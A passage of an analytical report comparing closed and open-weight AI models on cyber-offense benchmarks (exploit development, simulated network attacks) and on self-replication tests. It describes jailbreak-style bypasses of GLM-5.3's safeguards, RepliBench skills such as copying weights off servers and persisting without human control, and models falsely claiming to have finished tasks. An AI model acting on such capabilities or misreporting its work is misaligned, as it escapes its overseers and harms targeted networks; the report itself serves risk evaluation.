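| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous-generation | 14.3% | 68.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 13.9% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 6.7% | 88.9% |

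The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, matched Opus 4.7 and found more flaws than Opus 4.8. But Opus 5 found more than twice as many as Kimi K3 and four times as many as GLM-5.3. Opus 5's odds of finding a given flaw were 4.4 times Kimi K3's, a lead of about 260 points on CAISI's scale. That lead is close to the 276 points that separated GLM-5.2 from Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

All four open-weight models were more precise than Opus 5, probably because they reported only the more obvious flaws. A defender using one of them would waste little time on false alarms but would miss most of the flaws.

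Semgrep warns that results on this type of flaw vary from run to run, and GLM-5.3 scored below its predecessor. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, but random variation is unlikely to explain Opus 5's 34-point lead over Kimi K3. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark covers only one type of flaw, which Opus 5 may be unusually good at finding. The code is also public, so any of the models could have benefited from memorizing it in training.

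Earlier and harder tests gave similar results. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. The model was competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular found that GLM-5.2 made credible partial progress on the real products in FrontierCyber but solved nothing.

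## How far apart are the models at turning a known flaw into a working exploit?

In July 2026, the best closed models turned about half of the flaws in a difficult test into complete exploits, while the leading open-weight models completed none. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview, the strongest closed model of April. Newer closed models were stronger by then, but their lead over the best open-weight model had shrunk since July.

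### How ExploitBench scores a model

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) targets Chrome's V8 engine because the engine is unusually well defended. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who turns any of the 41 flaws into a working exploit.

The model receives the flawed version of the engine, a short description and the patch that fixed the problem. It has up to 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one command. The engine's normal defenses stay on. A program awards the 16 marks using secret values that change with every check, so a model can't earn marks by claiming success or repeating a value it saw earlier.

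| Stage | Marks | What the marks measure |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | Whether the model's input reaches the flawed code |
| Triggering | 3 | Whether the flaw causes visible misbehavior, such as a crash |
| Inside the sandbox | 4 | Whether the model gains control over memory in the area that holds a web page's data |
| Outside the sandbox | 5 | Whether it can locate, read and change memory in the rest of the program |
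| Takeover | 2 | Whether it can redirect the program and run code of its choice |

The sandbox is a barrier around the web page's data, meant to stop a flaw in the engine from exposing the rest of the browser. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which means running code of the model's choice. In the Anthropic report *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) compare this to taking control of an entire browser tab. An attacker would usually need another flaw to take over the whole computer.

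### Where the models stopped in May 2026

Lee and Brumley gave each model three runs at every flaw. The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each stage in at least one run.

| Model | Triggering | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | Code execution | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (restricted-access) | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
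| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |

The gap widened at each stage. Mythos Preview triggered about twice as many flaws as the open-weight models, and it was the only model that regularly escaped the sandbox. The other large closed models mostly stopped at the sandbox, and the open-weight models stopped one stage earlier.

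Mythos Preview's runs cost almost 40 times as much as Kimi K2.6's, but a bigger budget would probably not have helped the weaker models much. They stalled at widely varying points before the 300-turn limit.

The software around a model affected the middle stages more than the last one. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to keep going and submit work, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8. With OpenAI's own agent software, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on one flaw, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview.

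### Average scores from July to August

Later testers mostly report a single figure, the percentage of all available marks that a model earned.

| Published | Tester | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% |
| July 8 | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% |
| July 8 | CAISI | GPT-5.5 | 40.7% |
| July 8 | CAISI | Mythos Preview | 57.2% |
| July 23 | UK AISI and CAISI | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 24.4% |
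| July 23 | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 32.2% |
| July 23 | UK AISI and CAISI | Leading US models, average | 76.2% |
| August | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 54.4% |

GLM-5.2's score rose by three points in two weeks although the model had not changed. That is more than the standard error of about one point, so the two tests probably differed in setup or scoring. A difference of a few points between scores from separate tests is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

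GLM-5.2 earned little more than half as many marks on ExploitBench as either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, although Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described its agentic abilities as rivaling theirs.

### What partial credit hides

The average scores understate the July gap for an attacker who needs a finished exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading models 76%, but UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 achieved code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the leaders achieved it on 20 on average. The scores include marks for partial progress. If all 16 marks are available on every flaw, a model that triggers every flaw and then stops earns 5 of 16, or 31%. A model that also gains full control inside the sandbox but never gets out earns 9, or 56%.

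Kimi K3 may have had some chance of success despite its score of zero. If it had a 7% chance on each flaw, it would still fail on all 41 about 5% of the time. Even 7% would be far below the leaders' 49%.

Partial credit can also exaggerate a gap. The leading models of July scored 19 points more than Mythos Preview had in CAISI's test, but they achieved code execution on 20 flaws, only two more than Mythos Preview had in May. The extra points may have come mostly from earlier stages, although different testers produced the two counts.

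Partial credit does still separate the weaker models. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 completed an exploit, but Kimi K3 got further. Reporting the important stages separately is a good compromise. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) does this by giving the share of runs in which a model at least escaped the sandbox.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after the joint assessment of Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score. On CAISI's odds scale, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leaders shrank from about 330 points to about 190.

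Z.ai compared this with 78.0% for Anthropic's model and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with CyberGym, the model card *GLM-5.3* attributes Anthropic's score to Fable 5 with a fallback model, while Baptista and Chen's news report attributes it to Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is more plausible here, because if Fable's safeguards had passed the exploit requests to Opus 4.8, the score should have been near Opus 4.8's 38%.

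The comparison also seems to mix results from different testers. The scores Z.ai lists for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are identical to those in the joint assessment, and Z.ai describes running only GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. It ran GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, instead of the benchmark's standard software.

Two American assessments in September both found that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. CAISI published one of them on September 17 and called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. According to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Counting back from August, that places GLM-5.3 roughly level with the closed models of April.

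Anthropic's analysis, published on September 29, compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 built 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview built 56 (14%). The difference is smaller than its standard error, so the test doesn't show which model is better.

The tie may make GLM-5.3 look closer to Mythos Preview than it is, because Mythos Preview did much worse in Anthropic's September test than in Lee and Brumley's May results. In May, it typically achieved code execution in two of three runs on each of the 18 flaws it exploited, for a success rate of about 29% across all 41 flaws. Anthropic measured 14% in September. Either the setup or the version of Mythos Preview must have been less favorable in September. If the change hurt Mythos Preview more than GLM-5.3, the true gap is wider than two percentage points.

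GLM-5.3 may also have had an advantage because ExploitBench is public. Lee and Brumley had released the tasks and the public models' transcripts by May, so GLM-5.3 could have been trained on them. This is less of a concern with Anthropic's Binary Exploitation benchmark, which is internal. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that Mythos Preview succeeded on 6% and Kimi K3 on none. The difference between four and six successes is too small to tell GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview apart. But a model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 100 tasks less than 2% of the time, so GLM-5.3's lead over the models that scored zero is probably real.

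Both developers have an interest in these results. A high score helps Z.ai sell its model. Anthropic sells closed models and, as Tom's Hardware points out, is considering going public. Evidence that an open-weight model is dangerous supports Anthropic's case for restricting access, although it also shows that a rival has caught up with Anthropic's restricted model. CAISI sells no models, but it belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. Despite their different motives, all three organizations place GLM-5.3 near April's frontier, which makes that conclusion fairly credible.

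In May, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3's weights came out about three months later. The predicted wait was too long for this benchmark, but it could still be right for Mythos Preview's abilities as a whole.

For users without special approval, an open-weight model may now be better at developing exploits. Even with its system-level safeguards off, Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that Fable blocks, scored well below GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's weak safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

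### ExploitGym

ExploitBench covers one engine in one browser, so a model could do well on it through narrow expertise. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers much more software. Of its 898 tasks, 520 use flaws in ordinary programs and code libraries, 185 use flaws in V8, and 193 use flaws in the Linux kernel. The model starts with an input that already triggers the flaw. To pass, it must run unauthorized code, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw.

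| Model | Kind | Solved in two hours | Solved in six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May 2026, 898 tasks** | | | |
| Mythos Preview | Restricted-access | 157 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 120 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 54 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 15 | – |
| GLM-5.1 | Open-weight | 4 | – |
| **August 2026, 869 tasks** | | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 216 | 293 |
| Mythos 5 | Restricted-access | 181 | 247 |
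| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | 105 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 29 | 39 |

On this wider range of software, GLM-5.3 did not match Mythos Preview. In two hours, GLM-5.3 solved 12% of its tasks, while Mythos Preview solved 17% of the slightly larger set and GPT-5.5 solved 13%. GLM-5.3 was close to GPT-5.5, which also dates from April, so the lag is still about four months. It solved about half as many tasks as Mythos 5, the strongest closed model of August, and even with six hours it solved fewer than Mythos 5 did in two.

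Some flaws cannot lead to full control, so Epoch AI puts the ceiling for scores at 65%. Rescaling to that ceiling raises GPT-5.6 Sol's six-hour score from 34% to 52% and GLM-5.3's from 15% to 23%. Both scores rise by the same factor, but the gap in odds grows from about 185 points to about 225 because GPT-5.6 Sol is closer to the ceiling.

The time limit puts slow models at a disadvantage. Z.ai set its limits using typical speeds of 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At those speeds, GLM-5.3 can write up to about 830,000 tokens in two hours, and Kimi K3 needs almost six hours to write as many. When both models had two hours, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 36. With enough time to write roughly as much as GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 solved 70, which reduced the gap from 69 tasks to 35.

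Requiring the intended flaw also widens the gap between closed generations, with Mythos Preview solving about ten times as many tasks as Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues also count successes that used other flaws, which gives 226 for Mythos Preview and 36 for Opus 4.6, a ratio of about six. The second count is more relevant to real attacks, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

Some low scores may reflect models stopping early. Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6. But it averaged 54 model calls per task, compared with 286 for Opus 4.6, so it apparently stopped much sooner.

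All of the May results are for software with some standard defenses switched off. Wang and colleagues found that switching them on greatly reduced success rates, but not to zero.

### Why open-weight models were behind

One explanation is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder notes that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a developer collecting Fable's answers would get many about programming and few about exploits. The resulting model could do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench. The Decoder inferred this explanation from the accusation, and no tester has examined Kimi K3's training data.

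Distillation explains GLM-5.2's results less well. It trailed Mythos Preview by slightly less on ExploitBench (276 points) than on the programming test PortBench (300). If blocked answers had caused its weakness, it should have trailed by much more on exploits than on ordinary programming, which the safeguards allow.

GLM-5.3 is better evidence for another explanation, that open-weight models had received too little relevant post-training. Developers first train a base model on a large body of text, then improve it in post-training, often by letting it practice tasks. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. If so, that base model could already support far stronger exploit skills than GLM-5.2 showed.

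Z.ai calls the improvement "emergent" and says cyber skills grew faster than it expected as it scaled up post-training. But Axios reported that the training included practice on cyber tasks, so the improvement was at least partly intentional. Exploit development suits this kind of training because a program can check whether an exploit works, so the model can practice many times without a human grader.

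Comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 also suggests that what a model is trained on matters. In Z.ai's table, the two models are almost equal on two general coding tests, at 88.2% and 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 66.9% and 67.5% on DeepSWE. But GLM-5.3 leads by 22 points on ExploitBench, which general coding ability can't explain.

Post-training can include distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. GLM-5.3 could have learned some skills from rivals' models and others from Z.ai's own practice tasks. But much of the closed models' exploit ability is unavailable to the public, so their answers are unlikely to be the main source of GLM-5.3's sudden improvement.

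Deliberate filtering is the least convincing explanation. A developer that removed material about exploits from the training data to keep a model from learning to attack would probably also train the model to refuse these tasks. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, although it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits either. And if Z.ai had filtered the base model's training data, it would have been surprising for post-training alone to more than double the score.

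Model size may explain some of the gap that remains. Lee and Brumley found that Anthropic's larger models generally got further on ExploitBench than its smaller ones. But small models can build serious exploits when a person guides them. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit for Chrome. The work took eight hours of model time and 20 minutes of human attention, and cost $20.40.

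## How far apart are the models at attacking a whole network unaided?

Open-weight models are further behind on whole networks than on short tasks. In July 2026 the best of them completed AISI's simulated corporate attack in one run out of ten, and the strongest closed models completed it in six or seven. Two closed models have since completed an attack on a much harder network. The evaluation company Vals found a far smaller gap in a November test, but it gave the models more guidance and counted partial progress.

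### The Last Ones

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets. The model starts with access to that network, and AISI normally gives it ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, although its earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14.

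| Model | Released | Average steps, of 32 | Full solves in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Leading US models | By July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The figures for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and the leading US models come from the July assessment by UK AISI and CAISI. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* gives the averages for Opus 4.6 and the early Mythos Preview.

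Kimi K3 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. That is a shorter lag than GLM-5.2's seven months, but Kimi K3 still did clearly worse than even the weaker version of Mythos Preview. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst for its age. It did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though it lagged less on short tasks.

Ten runs is a small sample, but the gap between Kimi K3 and the leaders is probably not due to chance. If Kimi K3, with one solve, and the model with seven were equally capable, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

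The average number of steps understates this gap because the later steps take longer. In AISI's earlier paper, the best run completed 22 steps, or about 6 of the estimated 14 hours the full attack would take an expert. That averages about 16 minutes for each of those steps and about 48 minutes for each of the other ten. At those rates, Kimi K3's 17 steps would take an expert about 4.6 hours and the leaders' 28.5 steps about 11.2 hours. The leaders therefore completed 2.4 times as much work, measured in expert time, with 1.7 times as many steps.

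AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has only seven steps but was harder for the models. The most recent models in AISI's earlier paper, which covered releases up to February 2026, completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average. The stronger version of Mythos Preview later solved the range in three of ten runs, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI has published no separate open-weight scores for Cooling Tower, but says the results on its other ranges are broadly consistent with those on The Last Ones.

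### Why a long attack can widen a gap

Small differences compound over a long attack. Suppose that one model succeeds at each step 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, that the steps are independent and that one failure ends the run. Their chances of completing 32 steps are

0.95^32 = 0.19

0.90^32 = 0.03

The stronger model completes the whole attack about six times as often as the weaker one. On CAISI's odds scale, the gap between them grows from 130 points on a single step to about 330 on the whole attack.

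This simple model can be checked against AISI's results. If a model has the same chance p at every step and stops at its first failure, the average number of steps it completes is

p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p)

The table shows the value of p that would produce each observed average and how often a model with that p would complete all 32 steps.

| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Predicted full solves | Actual full solves |
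|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 92.3% | 8% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 22% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 25% | 10% |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 22 | 97.6% | 46% | 30% |
| Leading US models | 28.5 | 99.3% | 80% | 60–70% |

Every model completed the range less often than predicted. With ten runs per model, any single row is weak evidence, but the shortfall across all models suggests that the later steps are harder than the early ones, which fits the estimates of expert time.

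The calculation's other weakness is that it leaves out retries. When a real agent fails, it reads the error and tries again. With three independent tries at each step, a 90% chance of success becomes 99.9%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 3% to 97%. The stronger model's chance rises from 19% to almost 100%. Retries would therefore nearly eliminate the gap if failures were random.

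Since the gap persists, the weaker models probably fail repeatedly at particular steps. A single such step would be enough to produce the observed full-solve rates if the leaders got past it 65% of the time, Kimi K3 got past it 10% of the time, and the models almost always completed every other step. GLM-5.2's runs fit this explanation. AISI found that the model kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

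When a model stalls, the gap also depends on the token budget. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, so a tester who stopped the runs there would have ranked it first. At 100 million tokens, it was five steps behind Opus 4.6. This effect did not appear on short tasks.

Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps of The Last Ones with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. AISI's earlier paper found that progress rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, with no sign of leveling off. If that continued, Opus 4.6 would need about a billion tokens to match the 22 steps that the early Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models also usually got further at large budgets in mathematics and programming.

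### Weak hacking or weak planning

AISI cautions that a model may stall because it is weak at either hacking or long-term planning. GLM-5.2's results point toward planning, since it matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind it on the range. Irregular reached the same conclusion from its own tests. It found GLM-5.2's technical depth comparable to GPT-5.2's, Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on self-contained tasks. In long scenarios, GLM-5.2 often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit but failed to build on that progress in the remaining stages.

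This evidence is only suggestive, because short tasks cover only some of the skills that a network attack requires. GLM-5.2 could be as good as Opus 4.6 on average and still lack the one skill needed after step 11. Testers could check this by starting the model just past the step where it stalled. If it then made good progress, it probably lacked a specific skill, but if it soon stalled again, it probably has a more general problem.

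### CyScenarioBench

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long scenarios, measures planning as well as technique. A model has to put tasks in order, choose between branches and fix its own errors. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, each scenario has an attack tree that maps the possible routes and what each stage depends on.

| Model | Kind | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 59% |
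| Mythos 5 | Restricted-access | 36.7% |
| Mythos Preview | Restricted-access | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed, previous-generation | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed, previous-generation | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed, previous-generation | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed, previous-generation | 9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 0% |

Irregular published the figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures for the other closed models come from jc-aiwiki (2026), a website that summarizes Epoch AI's June data.

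GLM-5.3 is missing from the table because its published result uses a different measure. Help Net Security reports that it solved 3 of 13 scenarios (23%) at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The table's averages count every run, so GLM-5.3 would average 23% only if it solved those three scenarios on every run. With five runs per scenario and one success on each of the three, it would average under 5%.

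Even the upper limit of 23% is below the scores of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April. GLM-5.3 would have needed to succeed in 72% of its runs on those three scenarios to match Opus 4.8, and in 39% to match GPT-5.4, which came out in March. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so its lag was more than four months, and more than five unless it was fairly reliable on the scenarios it solved. This is somewhat longer than its lag on exploit development, where it roughly matched models from April.

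The gap to the frontier is much wider. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of its ten scenarios at least once, compared with three of thirteen for GLM-5.3. The models were tested on different sets of scenarios, so an exact ratio would not be very meaningful, but a few easier scenarios could not explain a difference this large.

Results for older closed models also depend on the setup. jc-aiwiki lists GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 at 0%, and Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios. But in its report on GLM-5.2, Irregular described GPT-5.2's end-to-end performance on the same suite as stronger. GPT-5.2 must have done better in some runs than in others, perhaps with different agent software, so scores near zero on this benchmark are a poor basis for ranking models.

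### Zero Energy

The Last Ones no longer challenges the strongest models, so AISI built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest, took five months to design, build and secure. AISI developed it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that monitors each machine for attacks. AISI gave the models an objective and no other guidance. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

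| Model | Completed runs | Solved | Median time per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0 | – |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between November 10 and 13 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below about 78% unlikely, at the 95% confidence level.

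The models also designed experiments to test their hypotheses about how the defended services worked, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. Since nobody had planted an attack route, the models could not succeed just by recognizing a familiar exercise.

GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure may exaggerate how far it is behind the Astra models. A run that ends one step short counts the same as one that never gets started, so a moderate improvement can turn every failure on a single network into a success if the older model falls just short and the newer one has some margin. On CyScenarioBench, which has several scenarios of varying difficulty, GPT-6 Astra's average was about twice Sol's.

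AISI has published Zero Energy results only for these three OpenAI models, so the gap to open-weight models has to be inferred from other tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was well ahead of GLM-5.3 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym. If Sol could not solve the range, GLM-5.3 very probably couldn't either.

A setup error made the range easier than AISI intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the models could reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials, so they skipped the stage of breaking in from outside. Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error matters more for judging how hard the range was than for comparing the models. AISI plans to test the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

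Help Net Security lists other differences from a real company:

- AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in security features, which did not work well on the virtual machines.
- The software had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
- The network was small and had no cloud services or real users.

Some of these differences could make a real network harder to attack, and others could make it easier. Large companies tend to have forgotten accounts and outdated machines that a new, carefully built network lacks. The NCSC considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

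The NCSC also expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. That would be March to May, counting from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November, or June with the seven-month lag that AISI measured for GLM-5.2 on its ranges. Both estimates hold only if open-weight developers can reproduce this advance as quickly as earlier ones. They reproduced Mythos Preview's exploit skills that quickly, but GLM-5.3 did less well on long scenarios.

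### The Vals test

Vals published results in November 2026 that seem to contradict all this. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of WIRED's report, describes two simulated scenarios, one in which the model had to enter a corporate network through a public website and another in which it had to compromise one company's network to reach another's. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, completed about 81% of the objectives on average, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73%.

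In odds, that is a lead of only about 80 points, but it averages two scenarios with very different results. On the harder, two-company scenario, the OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek completed 21 (68%), a lead of about 200 points. If the published averages weight the scenarios equally, DeepSeek must have been slightly ahead on the easier, single-company scenario, with about 78% to the OpenAI model's 75%.

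Guidance probably also narrowed the gap. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian news report, says that the models in the Vals test carried out multi-step instructions, which supply part of the plan. On Zero Energy, the models had to make the whole plan themselves. If open-weight models are weaker mainly at planning, as Irregular believes, the Vals instructions helped them with what they do worst.

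Scoring also contributed, because Vals gave credit for each objective. If the 27 and 21 objectives describe one run each, neither model finished the harder scenario, and both would have scored zero under Zero Energy's rules. But partial credit can't be the whole explanation, because The Last Ones also gave partial credit, and Kimi K3 still averaged only 53% of the steps there, compared with 89% for the leading US models. The Vals scenarios must also have been easier, more guided or both.

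The choice of models may also matter. The OpenAI model was a version of GPT-6 Sol, not GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy. Both news reports identify the other model only as DeepSeek, and it may be newer than the V4 Pro that did badly on The Last Ones.

The two kinds of test are relevant to different attackers. Someone with the expertise to plan an attack could give an open-weight model instructions like those in the Vals test and do almost as well as with a closed model. Frontier models have a much larger advantage when the attacker can only name a target and leave the rest to the model.

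### Networks without defenders

All the AISI results come from networks without active defenders. The Last Ones also has no defensive tools, no penalty for setting off alerts, and a path to the objective that was built in deliberately. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff to investigate warnings. RAND argues that tests of offensive ability should include active defenders.

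Defenders could widen the gap, because they make retries risky. If one failed attempt got a model cut off, the simple calculation would apply again, and a model with a 95% chance at each step would succeed about six times as often as one with a 90% chance. Weaker models would lose the most, since they depend more on retries. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the NCSC noted in March 2026 that attacks by the models of that time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

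But defenders could also narrow the gap between two strong models. GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's tests of evading detection, so it is apparently not much stealthier despite its progress in attacking networks. If a security team noticed and stopped both models early, Astra's greater skill in the later stages of an attack would not help it.

Speed matters as much as stealth, because defenders have to act on a warning in time for it to help. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) notes that the NCSC expects defenders could probably detect attacks of this kind. GPT-6 Astra's median solve would have given them almost two days to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solve took 5 hours and 18 minutes, short enough to start and finish while the staff were home for the night.

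## How far apart are the models at copying themselves and staying in operation?

No published study seems to have tested today's frontier and open-weight models on the same full replication test. In the closest comparison, from May 2026, the best open-weight model was less than six months behind the best closed one and clearly ahead of GPT-5.1, a closed model from November 2025. Outside a test, open-weight models may spread more easily than closed ones because their weights are already public and the smaller ones run on cheap hardware.

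### RepliBench

In April 2025, AISI published a benchmark that separately tests the skills needed for replication. AISI's *RepliBench* starts from a feared outcome, an AI system spreading across the internet without human control, and works backward to four groups of skills this would require, divided into 20 families of tasks. AISI's announcement lists 65 individual tasks in one place and 86 in another. The table gives the best score any model achieved in the third quarter of 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

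| Group of skills | Example of a task | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copying a model's weights off a protected server | 80% |
| Obtaining resources | Opening an account with a cloud provider | 84% |
| Replicating onto computers | Deploying a copy that can deploy further copies | 46% |
| Persisting | Keeping control of a network of machines | 70% |

Testing skills separately can show that a model is unable to replicate, but not that it is able to. A model that lacks a required skill can't replicate, but one that has every skill may still fail, because it would have to use them in sequence, on real systems, without anyone noticing. AISI acknowledges this limit in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, and adds that even a perfect score wouldn't mean a model would try to replicate unprompted.

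The scores in the table show how much the sequence matters. If a single model had all four of them, and success at each stage were independent of the others, its chance of completing the whole sequence would be

0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 = 0.22

The true figure for 2025 was probably lower, because the four best scores may come from different models and the tasks are simplified versions of the real ones.

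The skills a model needs also depend on how it replicates. A model that hijacks computers doesn't need to open a cloud account, and an open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights. Without that first stage, the chance of replicating rises from 22% to 27%. An open-weight model could therefore have success rates about 7% lower than a closed model's at each of the other stages and still replicate as often.

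AISI tested seven models for the original release. The best of them, which Palisade Research later identified as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each task. These scores allow ten attempts per task, so a model that succeeded on 7% of independent attempts would have scored above 50%. The five strongest models had similar strengths and weaknesses. They handled cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments well but struggled to deploy copies and keep access to machines.

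Three kinds of task stayed hard for all of them:

- passing the identity checks that financial services require, which no model managed
- setting up a robust, lasting copy of an agent from scratch
- getting weights past more realistic security

AISI expected the identity checks to become easier to pass soon, because image generators had improved since the tests. Models also failed some tasks for reasons unrelated to skill, such as claiming to have finished tasks they had not started or refusing to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

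The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 task families, and by summer 2025 two closed models had passed 60% on the same 11. AISI ran open-weight models on these tasks, but its report only plots their results on a chart without naming any of the models, so it gives no usable figure for the gap.

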